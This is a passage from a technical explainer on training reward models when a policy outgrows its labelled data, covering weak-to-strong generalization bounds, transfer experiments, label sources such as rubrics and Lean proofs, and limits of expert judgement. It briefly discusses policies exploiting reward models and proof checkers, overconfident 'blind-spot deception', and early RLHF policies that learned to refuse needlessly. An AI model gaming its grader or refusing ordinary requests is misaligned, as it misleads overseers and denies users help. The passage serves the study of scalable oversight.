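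*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this theory and traces the gain to examples that combine a pattern the weak model can use with one that only the strong model can learn. A labelled pair whose better program both runs and takes a lock would be such an example, but the seat-selling labels contain no such pairs.

### Errors the student cannot reproduce

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tie the gain to what the student fails to learn from its supervisor. Their student predicts a number, such as a score, by fitting a simple function on top of fixed pretrained features. After training, its predictions still differ somewhat from the supervisor's labels, and the average squared difference is called the misfit. They prove that

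student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where each error is the average squared distance from the truth. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.03, the student's error is at most 0.07.

The proof is geometric. Training picks the function closest to the supervisor's labels from all those the student can represent. Suppose the truth is also among those functions, and the set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Then the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. As in Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each. Intuitively, because the student can represent the truth, any part of the labels it can't represent must be error.

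Linear functions of fixed features form a convex set, so training only a final layer meets the convexity condition, but fine-tuning the whole network generally doesn't. If the student can only get within a squared distance ε of the truth, the guarantee weakens by a term of order √ε. Having a limited number of labels adds another term, which shrinks with the fourth root of that number, so halving this term takes 16 times as many labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to other losses, including KL divergence, but the inequality doesn't guarantee a significant gain.

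The gain can be zero. A large pretrained student surely represents whether comments are tidy, so it can exactly reproduce a labeler's mistaken preference for tidy ones. That mistake then adds nothing to the misfit, and the student keeps it.

The inequality requires all three quantities to be averages over the same distribution of inputs, and this condition fails above the labelled range. The seat-selling example meets the other conditions. The score is a weighted sum of two features, and the student can express the true weights, say 3 for running and 1 for a lock. But no labelled program has a lock, so the student's weight on locks affects neither its error on the labelled distribution nor its misfit. The inequality therefore holds whether the student adds a point for a lock or takes one off.

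A team can restore the condition by having the supervisor label the policy's current outputs. This replaces missing labels with faulty ones, and the theorem then applies if the student's features can also express the truth about those outputs. But the theorem guarantees an improvement only on average. Suppose 5% of outputs are in the upper tail. The student could have a higher error than the supervisor on those outputs (0.40 against 0.29) and a lower error on the rest (0.05 against 0.09), and its average error would still be lower, at about 0.07 against 0.10.

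Without convexity and a truth the student can express, misfit can be a bad sign. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, derive a bound that needs neither:

student's error ≤ (√supervisor's error + √misfit)²

With the same 0.10 and 0.03, the student's error could now be as high as 0.24. The size of the disagreement between a reward model and its labelers therefore doesn't show whether the model is more accurate than they are. This bound, too, averages over the weak model's outputs, so it doesn't limit the error on the outputs of a policy that now produces different ones.

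### Reward models tested on other datasets

Le and colleagues tested their weak-to-strong reward models on preference datasets that neither the supervisor nor the student had trained on. Three of the six datasets are about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained each reward model on one dataset and tested it on preference pairs from the other two in its group. With the Llama pair and the Qwen pair of models, this gives 24 transfers.

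They report three differences in accuracy:

- The raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's on the dataset they trained on.
- The out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on another dataset.
- The net transfer score is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy that the student lost relative to its supervisor on the training dataset.

The last measure penalises students that do well on other datasets but forget what they learned. In the SEAM method, the strong model writes rationales and the weak model picks the final label. A Llama student trained this way on HelpSteer3 scored 9.95 points above its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful but 15.67 points below it on HelpSteer3, for a net transfer score of −5.72.

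A Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss produced the most striking contrast, but between two figures that mean little. Its PGR was 1537.5% on that dataset, and its net transfer score was −0.39 on Anthropic Harmless. A tiny gap between supervisor and ceiling inflated the PGR, which appeared earlier as 15.4. The loss of 0.39 points is about nine of 2,298 test pairs, and it is smaller than the standard deviation across three training seeds, which was 0.77 points for both the student's and the supervisor's accuracy. On RAIL, the same student beat its supervisor by 1.54 points.

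Across all 24 transfers, students with plain training beat their supervisors 22 times, by 2.4 points on average. This is better than the paper's emphasis on fragility suggests. But a supervisor also loses accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset, so beating it can be a low bar. Four of the transfers make this clear:

| Trained on → tested on | Supervisor | Student, plain training | Student with ANCHOR | Strong model, correct labels from the training dataset | Strong model, correct labels from the test dataset |
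|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful (Llama) | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.2% | 61.0% | 72.6% |
| HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful (Qwen) | 59.4% | 59.4% | 56.8% | 58.4% | 71.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful → HelpSteer3 (Llama) | 64.3% | 68.9% | 66.3% | 67.8% | 79.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful → HelpSteer3 (Qwen) | 61.6% | 67.2% | 70.6% | 65.4% | 79.2% |

In the first row, the plain student beat its supervisor but was still not far above guessing. The last two columns are more relevant here, because they show that the strong model was 12 to 14 points less accurate with correct labels from the wrong dataset than with correct labels from the right one. Averaged over all the transfers, that gap was 5.22 points, and replacing the correct labels with the supervisor's added another 1.15. In these tests, missing labels therefore reduced accuracy on average by more than four times as much as faulty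 ones.

That ratio won't hold everywhere. The supervisors were never much worse than the ceilings on their own datasets, so the faults in the labels were mild. Better generalization may also be unable to recover some of the 5.22 points, because the datasets come from different judges who were given different instructions. For example, UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4, and Anthropic's come from people.

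#### What anchoring repairs

ANCHOR penalises the student when its final-layer states drift from the pretrained model's. The idea is that the pretrained model already has features that are generally useful for judging responses, and that training on one dataset's faulty labels replaces them with features specific to that dataset. The penalty also keeps the student closer to the setting of Charikar and colleagues, in which the student can only combine fixed features and so can't reproduce every mistake.

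A separate test supports the idea. Le and colleagues froze reward models trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a linear layer to each one's internal states, using correct HelpSteer3 labels. On Anthropic Helpful, this layer was right 60.0% of the time with ANCHOR's internal states and 55.1% with those from plain training. A penalty 100 times stronger kept the internal states closer to the pretrained model's but gave lower accuracy.

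With ANCHOR, the additional loss from faulty labels on unfamiliar datasets fell from 1.15 points to 0.23, but the 5.22-point loss that would occur even with correct labels remained. ANCHOR thus removes most of the loss caused by the supervisor's mistakes but does little about the loss caused by a lack of relevant labels.

ANCHOR's clearest failure is in the second row of the table, where the Qwen student did 2.6 points worse than its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful. Changing the penalty's strength or the layer it applied to didn't help. The strong model trained on *correct* HelpSteer3 labels also did worse than the weak supervisor on that benchmark, so the label errors can't be the main cause.

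#### A different dataset is not a better one

None of these transfers isolates a rise in response quality, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, in who wrote and judged the responses, and in response length. The preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. A reward model trained on HelpSteer3, released in 2025, and tested on Anthropic Helpful, from 2022, may well be judging worse responses than those in its training data.

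The opposite direction is probably the closest of these tests to an improving policy, and its results are mildly encouraging. In both of the last two rows, the plain student beat its supervisor by about five points and slightly beat the strong model trained on correct labels from Anthropic Helpful. But it was 10 to 12 points below a model trained on HelpSteer3 itself. Nobody has measured how much better the HelpSteer3 responses are, or how many of the test pairs contain two responses better than anything in the training data.

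### Supervisors who label unfamiliar material

The shift can also affect the supervisor first. When a team collects new labels for an improved policy, it asks people to judge outputs unlike those they know. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, simulated this by training supervisors on one kind of data and having them label another. The students trained on those labels and were tested on the second kind of data, so only the supervisors faced unfamiliar material.

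In one experiment, the supervisor learned from ordinary photographs and then labelled photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. The student was less accurate than its supervisor on 11 of the 19. In another experiment, an old image classifier labelled satellite images from a later period than its training images. The classifier was right 26.2% of the time, its student 25.7%, and a student trained on correct labels 59.7%.

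The results for language models were better. Jeon and colleagues used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on preferences from a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so these results are for policies, not reward models. GPT-4o compared the policies' responses. When a supervisor trained on helpfulness labelled harmlessness data, plain training gave a PGR of 0.22, about the same as the 0.23 for a supervisor trained on harmlessness. However, the comparison favours the helpfulness-trained supervisor, because its student had three times as many training examples.

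The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one. The student first trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree, with equal weights. Training then alternates between updating the student and shifting weight towards the supervisors whose labels best match the student's predictions. In most runs on images, the most accurate supervisor ended up with the most weight, although the method used no correct labels.

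RAVEN raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) on the harmlessness task to 0.59. Across three image datasets, it raised the average PGR from 0.02 to 0.16, which leaves most of the gap unrecovered. The supervisors in these runs differed only in their random seeds, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures the variety among human experts. Giving more weight to the right labeler also helps only if one of them is right. For example, if no labeler thinks of two customers clicking at once, no weighting of their votes will favour the answer with the lock.

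Osooli and colleagues studied how a student model behaves when its supervisor has no clear preference between two responses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on preferences from a 3-billion-parameter one, using PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data. Each model learned either by imitating preferred responses or by reinforcement learning, which gave four combinations on each dataset. They calculated a model's confidence in a response by comparing the average log probability per token that it gave to the two responses in a pair. They then counted the errors in which the student's confidence in the correct response was below 25% while the supervisor's was between 25% and 75%. They call these errors "blind-spot deception", but the measure detects only overconfidence.

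These cases made up between 0.2% and 45.7% of the student's errors. They were more common where the student's confidence varied more when the supervisor relabelled the data. The rank correlation was 0.93 across the eight settings and 0.89 without the most extreme one. The supervisor's training method also mattered, but in opposite directions on the two datasets. Among students trained by reinforcement learning on PKU-SafeRLHF, the share was 45.7% with a supervisor trained by reinforcement learning and 1.9% with one trained by imitation. On Anthropic's data, the shares were 7.3% and 16.2% respectively.

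A supervisor near 50% gives the student almost no guidance, so a confident student must have got its answer from elsewhere, as a reward model does when it adds or subtracts a point for a lock. That makes the measure interesting for the upper tail. But there were only eight settings, and the students were wrong on 2,339 to 2,802 of the 5,000 test pairs. Coin flips would be wrong on about 2,500, so the students' confidence scores are a doubtful stand-in for a reward model's scores. The test pairs also came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so the outputs were no better than the labelled ones.

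### Combining faulty labels with better outputs

None of the weak-to-strong experiments described so far sorts its test outputs by quality, so their evidence about the bottom right cell is indirect. The held-out-by-quality test already has weak training pairs, strong test pairs and correct labels for both, which is most of what a direct experiment needs.

The researchers would train a small supervisor on correct labels for half of the weak pairs and have it label the other half. They would then train two copies of a larger reward model on that second half, one with the correct labels and one with the supervisor's, and test both on new weak pairs and on strong pairs. The results might look like this:

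| Labels on the weak training pairs | Accuracy on weak pairs | Accuracy on strong pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 62% |
| Faulty | 76% | 50% |

In this example, faulty labels lower accuracy by 4 points on familiar outputs and by 12 on better ones. If the effects of faulty and missing labels simply added up, accuracy with both problems would be 58%, 8 points higher than it is. Testing either problem alone can't reveal this extra loss. With 1,000 test pairs of each kind, and two reward models that disagree on a fifth of them, the margin of error on the extra loss is about four points.

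A third copy, trained on the supervisor's labels for *strong* pairs, would show whether poor labels on better outputs are more useful than correct labels on worse ones. A fourth, trained on weak pairs with labels flipped at random until the share of wrong labels matches the supervisor's set, would show whether the pattern of the mistakes matters. If the fourth copy loses much less accuracy on strong pairs than the copy trained on the supervisor's labels, the difference probably comes from a consistent bias in the supervisor's labels, such as the half point for tidy comments, that decides the ranking once both programs run.

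## Getting labels on the better outputs

When a reward model has not been trained on outputs as good as the policy's, the most direct remedy is to label some of those better outputs and train the reward model on them. Teams can get these labels from four sources.

| Source | What the team does | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh judgements | Experts compare outputs from the current policy | Expert time in every round | The policy no longer writes what the old reward model underrates |
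| Stronger models | Experts or a model judge outputs from a better model | Access to a better model, plus the labels | The reward model learns the better model's style |
| Refined rubrics | A model compares excellent outputs and writes criteria that separate them | Many model calls for each prompt | A criterion separates outputs without measuring quality |
| Tests and proofs | A program checks each output | Writing good checks | All outputs that pass get the same score |

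### Asking labelers again as the policy improves

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores and attributed this to a lack of data in that range. Chaudhari and colleagues similarly explain that the labelled outputs came from the initial model and few deserved a high score.

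To fix this, Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its outputs, and mixed the new comparisons with the old ones. They then trained new reward models on the mixture, trained new policies against those models, and repeated the process.

A controlled experiment tested whether the new labels helped, using two datasets of equal size. One held about 44,000 comparisons from the base dataset. The other held about 15,000 of those, 15,000 from models that used a reward model to select among several samples, and 15,000 from policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. This was a single pair of runs on helpfulness only, but it suggests that, for the same number of labels, labeling better outputs helps more than labeling more of the old ones.

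The better outputs remained harder to rank. The final reward model, trained on all the data, was right on 74% of held-out pairs from the base dataset, 70% of those from selected samples and 67% of those from trained policies. The crowdworkers' judgments of the new policies still differed from the reward model's predictions.

New labels can still miss the best responses if labelers are asked the wrong question. For harmlessness, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the *more harmful* of two responses. From this data, the policy could learn what to avoid but little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. Policies learned to refuse, or to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A better reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness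 prompts, and planned to have labelers choose the best response in future.

Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's outputs more alike, so the pairs drawn from it may cover only a narrow range of outputs. Bai and colleagues countered this by collecting outputs from several training snapshots at once. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits the same iterative approach with significant gains in Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2, and describes each round as using a pair of policies.

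Mixing snapshots doesn't help with outputs that none of them writes. If the reward model gives the lock an extra point, the optimal seat-selling policy writes it 18% of the time. About 30% of random pairs then contain one locked and one plain program, and labelers soon confirm that the lock deserves its point. If the reward model takes a point away instead, the policy almost never writes the lock, and no labeler sees it. Fresh judgements are therefore good at exposing outputs that the reward model overrates, because the policy writes many of them, but they can miss underrated ones.

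A team can decide when to start a new round of labeling with a check that needs no new labels. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against the first model. Both models gave the policy similar scores early in training, but later the second model's scores fell below the first's. A growing gap is a reason to collect new labels. The absence of a gap is less informative because, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, both models may share a mistake. For instance, neither half of the seat-selling labels contains a lock, so both models could misjudge one.

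In 2025, Zhang and colleagues still called periodic human feedback the standard remedy, and described it as costly and slow. Simulations avoid the cost, but they leave out the possibility that people get worse at judging as the policy improves. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, for example, used a much larger reward model as the labeler and defined the true reward by its scores, so the labeler could not get worse in this way.

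### Borrowing outputs from a stronger model

A stronger model may routinely write the lock. The team samples pairs of its outputs, has experts or another model judge them, and adds the judged pairs to the labelled set. Zhang and colleagues suggest using extensive thinking or rewriting to produce better outputs when no stronger model is available.

Zhang and colleagues tested the approach on 5,000 medical prompts. For each prompt, they sampled one pair of responses from the policy's starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and another pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. GPT-4.1 judged which response in each pair was better. They fitted Bradley–Terry reward models to the Qwen pairs, the Gemini pairs, or both, and trained a policy against each reward model. They then measured how often GPT-4.1 preferred each policy's answers to Qwen3-8B's, and scored the policies on HealthBench, a medical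 benchmark with criteria curated by experts.

| Pairs used to train the reward model | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| From the starting policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| From Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Adding the stronger model's outputs raised the win rate by 3.9 points but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the extra pairs taught the reward model superficial features that GPT-4.1 favors. Chance could also explain the gain, since the difference between two such win rates has a margin of error of about four points with 1,000 test prompts.

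The experiment is weaker evidence against labelling stronger outputs than it may seem. The reward models were trained on the same pairs ten times instead of the usual once, which gave them plenty of opportunity to memorise surface details. The reward model in the second row was also trained only on comparisons between good responses. The policy mostly writes mediocre responses at the start, so this reward model had to separate poor responses from decent ones without having been trained to do so.

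Reward models can transfer between models of very different strength. Almost all of Bai and colleagues' comparisons were between outputs of 52-billion-parameter models, yet policies more than fifty times smaller also improved when trained against the resulting reward models. The smaller policies were less stable, which Bai and colleagues attribute to their outputs being unlike the labelled ones. Zhang and colleagues note that other researchers have successfully trained Bradley–Terry models on outputs from other models, using up to 20 million samples, 4,000 times as many as Zhang and colleagues used. Experts could judge only a tiny fraction of that many samples, and a specialised field may not have enough suitable prompts to produce them.

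A small team can reduce the style problem by editing the policy's outputs instead of importing a stronger model's outputs whole. For example, it can take a plain program written by the policy and add only the lock from the stronger model's program. The original and edited programs then share their comments, names and layout, so the reward model can't use any of these to predict the label. An expert must check that each edited program works, because a lock that works in one program may do nothing in another.

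### Writing rubrics from excellent outputs

A rubric's score depends only on the listed criteria, so a stronger model's tone doesn't affect the score unless a criterion mentions tone or tone biases the model that checks the criteria. But two excellent outputs often meet the same criteria and tie.

Zhang and colleagues break these ties with an algorithm that needs no human labels:

1. GPT-4.1 reads the prompt and writes an initial rubric, giving each criterion a weight from 1 to 3.
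2. Stronger models write a pool of candidate responses to the prompt.
3. A model scores all the candidates with the current rubric and selects the top two.
4. GPT-4.1 looks for what distinguishes these two, and adds, splits, rewrites or deletes criteria accordingly.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat with the revised rubric.

Each round selects the top two again, so the comparisons concentrate on the best responses in the pool. In the blood-clot example, two responses had tied. The new criterion about urgent imaging was worth 2 points, and another gave 1 point for noting that other nerves may be affected, which made the scores 25 and 22 out of 27.

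The gap depends on the checking model reading both responses correctly. The paper credits the winning response with mentioning other nerves and with linking the patient's eye pain and use of decongestants to an infection. The printed response does neither, though the paper may have shortened it. If the checking model instead made two mistakes, the correct score would be 21, and the response would lose to the one with 22. Checking errors like these can easily outweigh small differences between excellent outputs.

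#### How much the revisions helped

The next table shows the results of reinforcement learning with different rubrics. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" ones from a pool of 16 leading models. The last row shows a policy trained only to imitate two great responses per prompt.

| Training | Health win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate |
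|---|---|---|---|
| Initial rubrics | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| Revised with one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| Revised with one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Revised with four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
| Revised with four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |
| Imitation, no rubric | 25.8% | 0.300 | 26.0% |

The improvement from the initial rubrics to the best ones is too large to be chance. The benefit of diversity is less certain. The three-point gain in health is within the margin of error, though diverse pairs also did slightly better in finance and on both sets of general prompts. Zhang and colleagues did not test four *good* pairs, so the table doesn't separate the effect of better responses from the effect of more revisions at four pairs. In longer runs, policies trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, while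 those trained with the best rubrics declined much later.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this so that disagreements between the rubric writer and the judge wouldn't obscure the effect of the candidate responses. The win rates therefore measure how well the rubrics convey GPT-4.1's preferences, including any mistaken ones. HealthBench scores also rose, and they are more independent because experts curated the criteria. But HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so a policy trained to satisfy rubrics might score higher on it than the quality of its answers warrants.

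With 5,000 prompts and 16 candidates and four revisions per prompt, the method takes 80,000 candidate responses, 20,000 revisions and up to 320,000 gradings before training starts. Training for two epochs with 16 samples per prompt adds another 160,000 gradings. No expert has to do any of this, but every new prompt needs its own rubric, whereas a learned reward model can score responses to new prompts immediately.

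Experts would be most useful in step 4. The algorithm identifies how the top two responses differ but not which is better, and GPT-4.1 decides which differences deserve points. An expert could pick the better response and write down why. In the seat-selling example, the reason might become the criterion "takes a lock before checking for a free seat". That would penalise an equally safe program that lets the database check and subtract in one indivisible step. A better criterion is "never sells more seats than exist, even when requests arrive together", but then the checking model has to work out whether a program satisfies it.

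#### Updating the rubric during training

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, points out that a fixed rubric stops being informative once the policy meets all its criteria. If a share p of the policy's outputs meet a criterion with weight w, that criterion contributes w²p(1 − p) to the variance of the outputs' total scores, ignoring any overlap with other criteria. This is 0.25w² when p is 50%, about 0.05w² at 95%, and zero at 100%. Algorithms such as GRPO compare each output with its group's average, so a criterion that every output meets has no effect on training. A criterion that no output meets has no effect either, so adding one for the lock won't help a policy that never writes the lock.

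*DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to research a question and write a long report, adds criteria to its rubric during training. According to the survey, some criteria reward useful knowledge that is new in the policy's outputs, and others penalise tricks the policy has begun to use. A filter based on variance keeps the list from growing too long. A toy experiment in *DR Tulu* shows how inadequate an initial rubric can be. The prompt asked for a comprehensive survey of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering, but one sentence could satisfy the rubric because its only criterion was that the response mention the first paper to propose the technique.

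If designers remove a criterion that every output meets, the policy may gradually stop meeting it unless something else rewards it, and the new rubric won't detect the change. Keeping retired criteria and periodically rechecking outputs against them is safer. Changing the rubric also makes scores from different stages incomparable. *EvoRubric* (2026) tracks progress with a base rubric that stays fixed while other criteria change.

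*EvoRubric* also gives some idea of how much experts add. A policy trained with fixed rubrics written by a model scored 38.89 on held-out prompts, and one trained with fixed rubrics written by experts scored 41.83. Letting additional criteria evolve from the expert rubrics raised the score to 44.64, so updating the criteria helped about as much as starting with experts' rubrics instead of a model's.

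Updating rubrics increases the number of model calls. *EvoRubrics* (2026) compares the calls required by several methods at 32 sampled responses per training step. Fixed expert rubrics need 32 calls to the judging model, a method that asks an outside model for new criteria needs 40, and the paper's own method, which trains the rubric writer alongside the policy, needs about 80. Zhang and colleagues describe another approach in Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which uses self-critique that weighs criteria against the model's own prior judgement. This avoids fixed weights, but the critic's judgement then needs auditing too.

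### Tests and proofs

Some properties of an output can be checked without a judge. A load test with simultaneous requests can label every seat-selling program the policy writes with little effort, but the label's accuracy depends on the test. Suppose a program without locks oversells in one out of every 10,000 pairs of simultaneous requests. A test with 1,000 pairs detects this only 10% of the time, while one with 50,000 pairs detects it 99% of the time. A reward model trained on the weaker test would learn that locks make almost no difference.

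A formal proof can cover every case. Mathematicians can write such proofs in Lean, a programming language whose compiler accepts a proof only if each step is valid. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof.

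Checking all 722 manuscripts by hand would take a mathematician about three years at one working day each, and many would surely take longer. But one day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two of them took from the third. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

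#### What a Lean proof settles

If Lean accepts a proof, and the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, the theorem is almost certainly true, but the written proof that was translated into Lean may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative between −1 and 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they told the model to turn the proof into Lean code, it wrote a correct proof instead, and Lean accepted it.

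Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A lemma in the written paper bounds a function's derivatives using derivatives of another function up to four orders higher. The closest Lean theorem needs five orders, so it proves a weaker claim in a somewhat different way. The researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

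A Lean verdict is therefore a label only on the Lean code. A team that uses it to score the accompanying text could reward a policy for false written arguments if another model repairs them while translating them into Lean. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* also warns that Lean is still maturing and may have obscure bugs that AI systems could exploit.

#### What it leaves to people

Lean doesn't show whether a theorem is new or interesting, or whether anyone can learn from its proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. He told *New Scientist* that only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Other mathematicians disagreed about the writing quality. One called some of the texts AI junk, while another found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

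The Navier–Stokes proof raised the same problem. Mathematicians believed it was correct but had learned little from its 166 pages, as NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans".

That may be acceptable if correctness is the only goal. But if proofs should also explain, proof checks give no reason to prefer a clear proof to an impenetrable one, and the policy may drift towards whatever Lean accepts most readily. Similarly, two seat-selling programs can both pass a thorough load test even though one is much easier to maintain. Tests and proof checks can take over part of the experts' work, so that the experts only compare outputs that have already passed.

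### When labelers reach their own limit

Experts who can't tell which of two outputs is better will usually still choose one if the form requires it. The team therefore has to look for signs that the choices have become unreliable.

Falling agreement is the easiest sign to measure. If two experts judge a pair independently, each with a probability q of being right, they agree with probability

A = q² + (1 − q)²

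Two experts who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of pairs. At 70% accuracy they agree on 58%, and at 50% they agree on half. If two experts do better than chance and agree on a fraction A of pairs, the fraction each gets right is q = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. Agreement of 68%, for example, implies that each expert is right about 80% of the time.

The formula assumes that the experts make unrelated mistakes. If both prefer tidy comments, they can agree often and be wrong together. A team can check for this by including pairs whose correct answer it knows, such as a program that passes the load test and one that fails. Experts who agree but get these pairs wrong are making the same mistakes.

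More ties can mean that the outputs are equally good, or that labelers can't tell which is better. To separate the two, the labeling form can offer both "equally good" and "can't tell" as answers. If experts with more time or better tools then find a clear winner in many of these pairs, the original labelers had reached the limit of what they could judge. If they don't, the remaining difference may be too small to matter.

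Changes in experts' verdicts can also show how reliable quick labels are. In First Proof, a challenge of ten research-level mathematics problems, experts soon questioned several solutions that had initially looked credible, Scientific American reported. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) states that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. A team can record each expert's verdict after ten minutes and again after a thorough check. If a fifth of the quick verdicts change, at least a fifth of the labels based on quick reading are questionable.

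Finally, the team can ask experts to improve the policy's outputs, then have other experts compare each edited version with the original without knowing which is which. If the edited versions win 75% of the time, the experts can still see what is missing. If they win about half the time, the experts are no longer making improvements that their colleagues recognise. With 100 outputs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. A result near half is an early warning, but it doesn't prove that the labels are bad, because people can often recognise work that they couldn't have produced. Experts may also find nothing to improve in an output, such as a seat-selling program, because it is already finished.

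Some mathematicians appear to be near this limit already. One who wrote about OpenAI's manuscripts said that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, rests on a sound mathematical basis. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and according to the Hindustan Times article, a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. A policy in training produces thousands of outputs an hour. In 2025, Terence Tao said of training models on long proofs, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

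### Dividing 1,000 expert comparisons

Suppose a team can pay for 1,000 comparisons between outputs of its current policy. The policy is about as good as picking the best of four samples from the old one, and labelers had judged four outputs per prompt. By the earlier counting formula, both outputs are above the labelled range in 33% of random pairs, so choosing all the pairs at random would yield about 330 comparisons above that range.

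To get more labels on better outputs, the team has a strong model compare each new output with the best labelled one, then selects pairs in which both outputs seem better. Suppose both are in fact better in 80% of the selected pairs. The table shows several ways to divide the budget. The fourth column is the chance that the random pairs include at least one example of a fault that occurs in 1% of pairs. The last column is the margin of error on the reward model's accuracy over all current pairs, if that accuracy is about 75%.

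| Random pairs | Selected pairs | Labels in the upper tail | Chance of seeing a 1% fault | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 330 | Over 99% | 3 points |
| 500 | 500 | 565 | 99% | 4 points |
| 200 | 800 | 706 | 87% | 6 points |
| 100 | 900 | 753 | 63% | 8 points |
| 0 | 1,000 | 800 | None | No estimate |

Using 200 random pairs and 800 selected pairs is a reasonable choice. It yields more than twice as many upper-tail labels as random sampling alone. Replacing the 200 random pairs with selected ones would add only 94 more upper-tail labels, and the team would lose its only unbiased sample of what the policy writes. For example, the selecting model may not recognise the lock as an improvement, in which case it would never choose a pair where both programs have the lock, while random sampling still could.

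Selecting pairs by their reward-model scores would take fewer resources, but it would favour outputs that the reward model already rates highly. This would help find exploits but would be bad for finding underrated outputs. A team worried about exploits could reserve 50 of the 800 comparisons for the highest-scoring outputs.

Another 100 of the 800 should go to second opinions, to measure agreement among the team's experts. If the other 700 all go to selected pairs, the number of upper-tail pairs with labels drops from 706 to 626. The team can then estimate agreement with a margin of error of about nine points, which is enough to notice a fall from 82% to 58%.

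The team should first hold the 200 random pairs out of the training data and use them to test the new reward model. It can add them to the training data in the next round, when 200 new random pairs take their place. The best split between selected and random pairs changes as the policy improves. Once the policy is as good as picking the best of 16 old samples, both outputs are above the old range in 71% of random pairs. Selection then raises the number of upper-tail labels only from 710 to 782, so the team might as well sample most of its pairs at random.

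## Training further when no new labels can be had

Sometimes a team can't get labels on its policy's best outputs, because the experts are too few, too slow or no longer able to judge. It can stop training early or penalise KL divergence more heavily. It can train an ensemble of reward models and lower the score of any output on which they disagree. It can also cap scores at the level of the best labelled outputs, or adapt the reward model to the policy by using the reward model's own scores as labels. None of these methods adds expert judgments about which of two excellent outputs is better, and the first four make training safer by giving up improvements.

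### The price of caution

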